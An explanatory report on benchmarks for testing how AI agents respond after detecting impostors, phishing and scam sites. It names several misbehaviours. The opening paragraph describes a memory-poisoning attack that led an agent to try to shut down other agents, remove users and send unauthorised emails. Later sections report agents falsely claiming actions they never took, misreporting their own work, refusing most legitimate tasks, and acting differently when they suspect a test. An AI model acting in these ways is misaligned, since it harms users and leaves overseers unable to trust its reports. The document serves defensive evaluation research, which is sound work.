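A researcher planted a linked document in Ash's memory. The researcher had persuaded Ash to help write it as a "constitution" for the Discord server, then added holidays on which Ash had to behave in particular ways. On "Agent's Security Test Day", the text encouraged Ash to make other agents shut down, and Ash tried to. Ash also followed the planted instructions to remove people from the server and send unauthorised emails, and it shared the document with other agents without being asked.

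Dana's agent should therefore be unable to read the evidence store. The software can write the agent's stored warning about the impostor in fixed fields, such as an account ID and a case number, without quoting the message. Even the display name is risky, because an impostor can choose a name that contains an instruction. If analysts use another AI system to search the evidence, that system should not be able to send messages or change anything outside the search.

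### Evidence or speed?

Preserving evidence and stopping the harm rarely conflict if the software saves records continuously. For example, holding a payment doesn't alter the email that requested it, and a copy of that email already exists. They do conflict when some evidence exists only in a live session. The security team may lose the chance to see what the impostor was doing if it ends the impostor's session, and may lose the current conversation if it shuts down the agent.

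If money or private data is still leaving, stopping the harm should come before saving evidence. Suppose the impostor has already stolen $48,000, and copying the live session would take three minutes and raise the chance of recovering that money by five percentage points. The copy is worth $2,400. If the impostor is stealing another $1,000 a minute, waiting for the copy costs $3,000, so the team should end the session at once. At less than $800 a minute, copying first would be better. A team in the middle of an attack won't know the real figures, so a fixed rule to stop the theft first is safer than a calculation.

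OpenAI's guide divides the response into stopping, containing, recovering and learning, with no separate step for saving evidence. Once the immediate danger is over, the analyst should save evidence before starting recovery, because cleaning up destroys a lot of it. For example, the rule that forwards Dana's mail to an outside address may be the best lead to the impostor. The analyst should switch the rule off immediately to stop the leak, save a copy of it with its creation time, and only then delete it. She should also pause the agent and copy its memory before resetting it.

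## How can a benchmark test what agents do after detection?

Dana's employer could use a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them, to learn how its agent responds to impostors before a real one writes to it. But most benchmarks of agents under attack measure only whether the attack worked. An agent that silently ignores the $48,000 request therefore gets the same score as one that phones Dana, although only the second gives her a chance to protect her colleagues.

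### How AgentPhishing counts a detection

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) gave agents one email at a time, with its sender, subject, text and links. The agent chose one of eight actions: report, archive, ignore, unsubscribe, reply, follow up, click a link or provide information. It could also draft a reply, though the test never sent anything.

An AI system wrote the phishing emails and adapted them to each target agent. One model wrote emails from a prompt, and a second made small edits to the prompt, keeping an edit only if the target agent then did worse. A third model rejected prompts that produced unrealistic emails. All six target agents caught every phishing email from older public collections. When each agent faced emails adapted to it, Qwen3.7-Plus caught none and complied with 83% of the malicious requests, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still caught every email.

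The researchers then wrote a single prompt based on the kinds of persuasion that had worked best and tried it on nine more agents. Four older or cheaper models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Max) detected under 10% of the phishing emails and complied with over 45%. The other five, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, detected at least 90% and complied with at most 9%.

Each agent saw only 20 emails, of which 11 were phishing, so one email changes the detection rate by nine percentage points. An agent that caught none of the 11 could still have a true detection rate of up to about 28%. The gap between the two groups is much too large to be chance, but the order of the agents within each group means little.

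A bigger problem for Dana is that the test counts reporting, archiving, ignoring and unsubscribing equally as detection, although only reporting tells anyone about the email. In one batch, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100% on 12 phishing emails, but the paper's other figures imply that it reported only nine and told nobody about the other three.

Archiving is also a normal thing to do with a harmless email. GPT-5.6 took one of the four "detecting" actions on eight of the nine harmless emails in its batch, and it reported five of those emails. The total of eight is weak evidence of false alarms, since the agent may just have been tidying the inbox, but the five reports are worrying because each would have taken up somebody's time.

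### AgentBait and SCAM

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, introduced AgentBait, a set of attacks on agents that use websites, such as a customer survey that ends by asking for a bank card number. The researchers ran 500 such tasks on five open-source agent frameworks using GPT-4o, now an old model, and the attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average. They judged success from logs of what each agent clicked and typed, which is much more reliable than asking the agent.

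The AgentBait study also examined 824 attacks that failed. The agent had refused in 72% of them. In the other 28%, it had run out of time, got stuck or picked the wrong part of the page, so those failures aren't evidence of caution. AgentBait doesn't score warnings or reports, so a refusal counts the same whether or not the user hears about it.

SCAM, a benchmark from the password manager company 1Password, scores agents on whether they warn the user. Meller (2026), in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, describes 30 workplace scenarios with simulated email, web pages and a password vault. A model scores higher if it warns the user and refuses than if it warns but complies, and it scores lowest if it complies without noticing anything. Average scores for eight models ranged from 35% to 92%. Giving the models short written security guidance that mentioned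 none of the scenarios cut critical failures across all runs from 287 to 10.

A test also has to record when the agent gave its warning. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model without the guidance, typed the user's password into a fake login page and only then explained that the page might be fake. A grader who read only its final message would have rated it highly.

SCAM still doesn't test whether a warning goes to the right person. In one scenario on 1Password's site, an outside partner asks for login credentials, and the user trusts the partner without checking. The user is genuine, so the agent can warn them in the chat. If an impostor had been using the user's account, the impostor would have received that warning instead.

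### Newer tests that come closer

Two benchmarks from November 2026 cover more of what happens after detection. One of them, *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones, then sent agents there to shop, invest or download software. An agent gets credit for a detection only if it avoids the harmful final step and warns the user, so stopping without a warning counts as a failure.

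This rule changes how the agents compare. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each warned the user on only 79% of the scam sites. Luna looks safer if we count only how often each agent avoided the harmful step, which was 89% for Luna and 82% for Haiku. But when Luna avoided the step without warning the user, it had stopped for some other reason, asked for more input or run out of steps.

ScamWorld also measures how often agents notice a problem and carry on. Agents still paid in 328 (23%) of the 1,433 episodes where they noted a concern about a payment. When the site requested passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet, they went ahead in only 3 of 360. Many agents treated the user's original request as permission to accept whatever terms the site added. In 164 of the 220 episodes where an agent had a specific concern, wrote a message and was deceived anyway, the concern appeared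 only in its private reasoning.

The other benchmark, *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), involves impersonation. An attacker poses as someone the user trusts, such as their mother, and asks the user's agent for money over a long conversation. In half of the 320 tasks, the agent can check the story, for example by phoning the family. In a quarter, nobody can be reached, and in the last quarter, accomplices answer and confirm the lie. On the Chinese-language tasks, the attack success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against the small model Qwen3-8B. Every model checked less than a third of the claims it could have checked.

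He et al. also counted the times an agent claimed to have taken an action it had not taken, such as calling the police. Claude Opus 4.6 did this 195 times in 160 tasks. But none of SEA's five scores records whether the agent told its user about the attack. An agent can also earn credit for checking a story with an accomplice, a mistake similar to Doug and Mira's.

Neither benchmark has an impostor who claims to be the agent's own principal. A test for Dana's agent could combine ScamWorld's rule about warnings with SEA's hijacked phone lines, but it would need new episodes.

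### Pairing each impostor with a genuine request

An agent can get a perfect score on impostor episodes by treating everyone as an impostor. The benchmark therefore needs to pair each impostor episode with one that involves the real principal and is otherwise as similar as possible.

| Impostor episode | Genuine twin | How the agent can find out |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown account in Dana's name asks for $48,000 | Dana writes from an account on her new phone | It calls the number on file |
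| A thief logs in to Dana's account from abroad | Dana is travelling | She announced the trip through a separate channel |
| A thief uses her account on an unfamiliar laptop | Her assistant uses it with her permission | It checks his recorded permission and asks Dana |
| A stranger falsely claims that a thief has Dana's accounts | Dana really has lost her accounts | Omar finds her in person |

The second and third rows cover account takeovers, and the last covers both true and false claims of a takeover. Each pair should use the same wording wherever possible, because if the impostors write worse emails than the real Dana, an agent can pass by judging the writing style.

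The benchmark's impersonators should also write calmly. The most effective emails in AgentPhishing presented the request as the next step in work already under way. When Tan and colleagues replaced this framing with authority and urgency, both agents they tried caught every phishing email. A benchmark that relies on authority and urgency would therefore make agents look safer than they are.

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents send passwords to fake sites. It matched each phishing case with a legitimate one that had the same service, type of request and security instructions. On the phishing cases alone, Claude Opus 4.8 would have looked successful at managing an inbox, because it leaked information in only 1.8% of them, but it also left 88% of the legitimate tasks undone. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of case,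 was 54.9%, barely above the 50% it would get by refusing everything.

A stricter measure than balanced accuracy is the share of pairs in which the agent does the right thing both times. An agent that always raises the alarm, or never does, gets 50% for balanced accuracy but zero for pairs.

In some pairs, the agent can't tell the two episodes apart until Dana answers the phone. Until then, it should hold the payment and call her in both episodes. The test shouldn't count that call as a false alarm, but it should count one if the agent locks Dana's account before asking her, or still alerts the security team after she has confirmed the request.

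Some episodes should begin after detection. For example, the help desk could tell the agent at the start that a thief has Dana's account. Every agent then knows about the impostor, so differences in score come from how they respond. Without these episodes, a tester can't tell an agent that never noticed the impostor from one that noticed and did nothing.

### What should vary between episodes?

The right response depends on the circumstances, so the test should change them one at a time. The payment could be $50 or $48,000. It could be an instant transfer or a draft that the agent can cancel. A call to Dana's number could reach her, go unanswered, or reach the impostor, who has taken control of the number. The written policy could allow the agent to block payments to new suppliers, forbid it, or not mention it.

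These options make 36 combinations. Running both halves of all four pairs under each combination takes 288 episodes, or 864 with three runs of each. Repeats are worthwhile because agents and simulated attackers behave differently from run to run. When He and colleagues repeated parts of their test three times, the attack success rate typically varied by about seven percentage points.

The policy is the most useful thing to vary, because a test with only one policy would miss agents that ignore it. An agent that blocks the payments under every policy isn't using the policy, even though it gives the right answer in a third of the episodes.

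The test should also vary whether the agent has a trusted channel and how easy that channel is to find. In SEA, attacks succeeded much more often once the agent couldn't check the story with anyone. In one part of CredLeakBench, the user had a real task to finish, and the agent had to ignore a phishing link and log in at the genuine site. The best model, GPT-5-mini, did this in 27.7% of cases. It succeeded 38% of the time when the password vault contained the full address, but 17% when it had to find the official domain in an old email. Dana's agent might likewise use a phone number in its instructions but miss the same number in a staff directory.

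### Scoring an episode

Eight scores cover most of what Dana needs from the agent after detection:

| Score | What the tester checks |
|---|---|
| Harm prevented | How much money and data left, compared with an agent that always obeys |
| Right recipient | Who received the warning or alert |
| Separate channel | Whether the agent reached Dana by a route the impostor didn't control |
| Time taken | Minutes from the suspicious request to the first warning that arrived |
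| Truthful and complete warning | Whether each statement matches the records, and whether the request, account, time and payment status are all there |
| Evidence intact | Whether the original messages and logs still have the same hashes |
| Authority respected | Whether the written policy allowed each action the agent took |
| Warning remembered | What the agent does when the impostor returns in a new session |

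In a genuine episode, the first score measures harm the agent caused, such as a late payment, a locked account or an accusation against Dana's assistant.

Suppose a thief has taken over Dana's work account. The agent refuses to pay and emails a warning to that account, so only the thief learns that it is suspicious. It also claims to have alerted IT, but it hasn't. AgentBait would count the refusal as a failed attack and would not score what the agent did next. Under these scores, the agent prevents the first loss but fails on recipient, channel and truthfulness.

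The tester should score the final state of the systems, because an agent can report its work incorrectly, as Ash did after disabling its email. Ahmed and colleagues took their results from a log of what each simulated website received. For Dana's agent, the equivalent records are the payment system, the phone log, the security team's inbox and the evidence store.

The tester should also compare what Dana approved with what the payment system did. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) cites research on released agent products that ran a different action from the one a person had approved. For example, Dana might confirm by phone a payment to her usual supplier, while the pending payment is set to go to the account ending 4417.

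To measure the last score, the tester should end the conversation, open a new private channel and try the impersonation again, as Ash's impostor did. The real Dana should also write in a new session, because an agent fails too if it applies the remembered warning so broadly that it refuses her.

A single combined score can hide serious failures. AgentPhishing's combined score gives half its weight to missed detections and 30% to compliance, and a higher score is worse. An agent that archives every phishing email but drafts replies giving away the passwords would score 0.3, assuming it raised no false alarms. One that recognised none of the emails but never gave anything away would score 0.7, although it did less harm. For Dana's agent, paying the thief or exceeding its authority should fail the episode, however good the warning was. The tester can report the other scores separately.

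### Two agents with almost the same accuracy

Suppose two agents are each tested on 100 impostor requests and 100 genuine ones. Agent A raises an alert on 98 of the impostor requests and 20 of the genuine ones. Agent B raises an alert on 80 of the impostor requests and 1 of the genuine ones. The table also shows what would happen with 100,000 requests in actual use, 100 of them from impostors.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
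|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 89% | 89.5% |
| Impostors caught in 100,000 requests | 98 | 80 |
| False alerts in 100,000 requests | 19,980 | 999 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 0.5% | 7.4% |

Balanced accuracy makes the agents look almost identical because it gives impostors and genuine requests equal weight, while in practice genuine requests are 999 times as common. Agent A catches 18 more impostors but raises 18,981 more false alerts, or about 1,050 for each extra impostor it catches.

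Which agent is better depends on what happens after an alert. If each alert leads to a $20 phone call, agent A's extra false alerts cost about $380,000, while its extra catches save $864,000 (18 × $48,000). If each alert instead takes an hour of an analyst's time at $100, the extra false alerts cost $1.9 million, and agent B is better. The agents break even when a false alert costs about $46. But agent A would phone about one genuine requester in five, and people who get that many calls may start to say yes without listening.

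Agent A's numbers are realistic. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent that investigates security alerts recognised 97.1% of real attacks but raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases (27%). According to the paper, experienced human analysts typically detect 85–90% of attacks and raise false alarms on 20–30% of harmless cases. The test cases had already triggered an alert, so the agent would probably do better on ordinary requests.

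*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends fixing a false-alarm rate, reporting the detection rate at that level, and reporting results separately for each kind of case. Dana's employer could ask how many impostors each agent catches when it alerts on no more than 1% of genuine requests. The agents would have to report a probability of impersonation so that the tester can adjust the cut-off. The separate results might show that nearly all the false alarms involve assistants, which the employer could correct by recording the assistants' permissions.

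A hundred genuine requests are also far too few to measure the false alarm rate. One false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.03% to 5.4%, so Agent B might raise anywhere from 25 to 5,400 false alarms in 100,000 genuine requests. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 genuine requests in a row without a false alarm.

The twins can't serve as those 3,000 requests because they are designed to look unusually suspicious. Most of Dana's payments don't follow a new phone or a trip abroad. The forecast for 100,000 requests is valid only if the genuine requests in the test resemble everyday ones, so the tester also needs a large random sample of ordinary requests.

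### When people disagree about the right answer

A written policy settles many cases. For example, an agent that locks an account fails if the policy allows only the help desk to do so. But people may reasonably disagree about whether to wake Dana at 3 a.m. over a payment that is already on hold, or whether to tell her employer that she shared a password.

Before any agent takes the test, the tester should ask several people, including security staff and people in Dana's position, to judge these cases. The judges should list every acceptable response instead of choosing a single best one. If they can't agree on a case, the tester can still publish what each agent did but should leave the case out of the scores. Otherwise, agents lose marks for disagreeing with whoever wrote the test, and a developer who trains on those marks would spread that person's opinion to every user.

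### When the agent suspects a test

An agent may behave differently if it realises that a test scenario is fake, but test designers often have good reasons to use obvious fakes. AgentPhishing, for example, allows only fictional companies and requires any secrets in its emails to be clearly false, such as "PasswordExample!". An agent that notices this might be more careful than usual, or it might hand over a password because it knows the password is worthless.

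The little evidence from ScamWorld is reassuring. Telling three models that their payments were real and irreversible changed deception by only one percentage point and detection by two, though the models may not have believed this.

Hints about scams matter much more. A one-sentence reminder that some websites are fraudulent cut deception by 24 points. When Wu and colleagues asked all six ScamWorld agents directly whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites, but during ordinary tasks they stopped and warned the user on only 75%. A test would therefore overestimate how well Dana's agent protects her on a normal day if its instructions mentioned impostors or if every second message came from one. The impostor should appear once, in the middle of routine work.

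The genuine twins help here too, because an agent that assumes every odd request is a test will raise false alarms on them. Dana's employer can also run occasional drills on the live agent, with the payment system set to block any payments. If the agent does much better in the benchmark than in the drills, the benchmark is probably too easy to recognise as a test.

The simulated environment could affect the results in other ways. Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart tested whether agents leak data (Singapore AISI, 2026). They agreed on the main features of the test, but each built its own environment to see whether this changed the findings. Results also depend on who designs the attacks. In SEA, tasks that people designed with anti-fraud specialists succeeded against Qwen3-8B 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best set designed by an AI model. The AI-designed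 attacks involved asking for too much money too soon and mentioning details that didn't exist. A benchmark with attacks like these could overstate how well an agent resists impersonation.

### Can an AI model grade the answers?

Software can check most of the eight scores by reading records, but a person or another AI model has to judge whether a warning is truthful and complete. Paying people to read thousands of warnings is expensive, so most researchers use a model.

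These graders are good but not perfect. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The ScamWorld grader scored 0.87 against human judgements of 111 responses. The SEA grader scored 0.86 on when an agent recognised the attack, but 0.79 on whether the agent falsely claimed to have acted. It sometimes mistook a conditional statement for a claim, so it might count "If you don't reply, I'll call IT" as a claim to have called.

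Even a small error rate matters when failures are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 warnings contain a false claim. If a grader catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, about 20 of its 30 flags will be wrong. Most of agent A's alerts are false for the same reason. A person should check the flagged warnings before anyone calls an agent dishonest.

Giving an AI grader less to judge is better than adding more graders. Three other models each agreed with ScamWorld's main grader on 99% of responses, but all four may misread the same sentence. The grader can instead list the claims in a warning, such as "payment on hold" and "IT alerted at 10:50", and software can then look up each one in the records.

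### What happens when developers train on the scores?

Developers will use a good benchmark to improve their agents. If the benchmark rewards an agent for every impostor it reports but doesn't penalize false alarms, the agent will learn to report everyone.

A penalty for false alarms may not be enough, because half of the paired episodes involve impostors. With the error rates from the earlier example, a flagged request is 99% likely to come from an impostor in the benchmark, compared with 8.7% in Dana's real inbox. An agent trained on the pairs could learn to alert the security team immediately when it should phone Dana. To match a world with one impostor in 1,000 requests, each genuine episode would have to count 999 times as much as each impostor episode. It is simpler to train mostly on ordinary requests and keep the pairs for testing.

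Instructions to be careful can have a similar effect. In CredLeakBench, cautious wording from the user cut GPT-5-mini's leaks by 50 percentage points, but also cut its completion rate on legitimate tasks by 47 points. In SEA, a safety prompt cut the success rate of attacks on GLM-5 from 62% to 37%. However, the number of times the model falsely claimed to have taken an action rose from 187 to 221, so the prompt partly made it sound safer without making it act more safely.

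He and colleagues got better results by rewarding individual steps. They trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for checking a story and penalties for dangerous actions such as transfers. The success rate of attacks on the Chinese tasks fell from 84% to 39%, false claims fell from 120 to 37, and the trained model refused only 5% of genuine requests. In a smaller comparison, a version rewarded only at the end of each conversation learned to refuse without finding out who was asking, and checked 14% of claims instead of 25%.

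Even this kind of reward has limits. After two more rounds of training, the model checked fewer claims and more attacks succeeded. A reward for each check could also teach Dana's agent to phone her about her lunch order, or to call a number that the impostor controls. The reward should depend on whether the call reached the right person and was worth her time.

Developers also need test episodes that they never train on. He et al. kept all 320 of their human-written tasks out of training, but the same AI model produced the attacks in both training and testing, so the trained agent may have learned that model's attack patterns. The final test for Dana's agent should include impostors played by a different model and by people.
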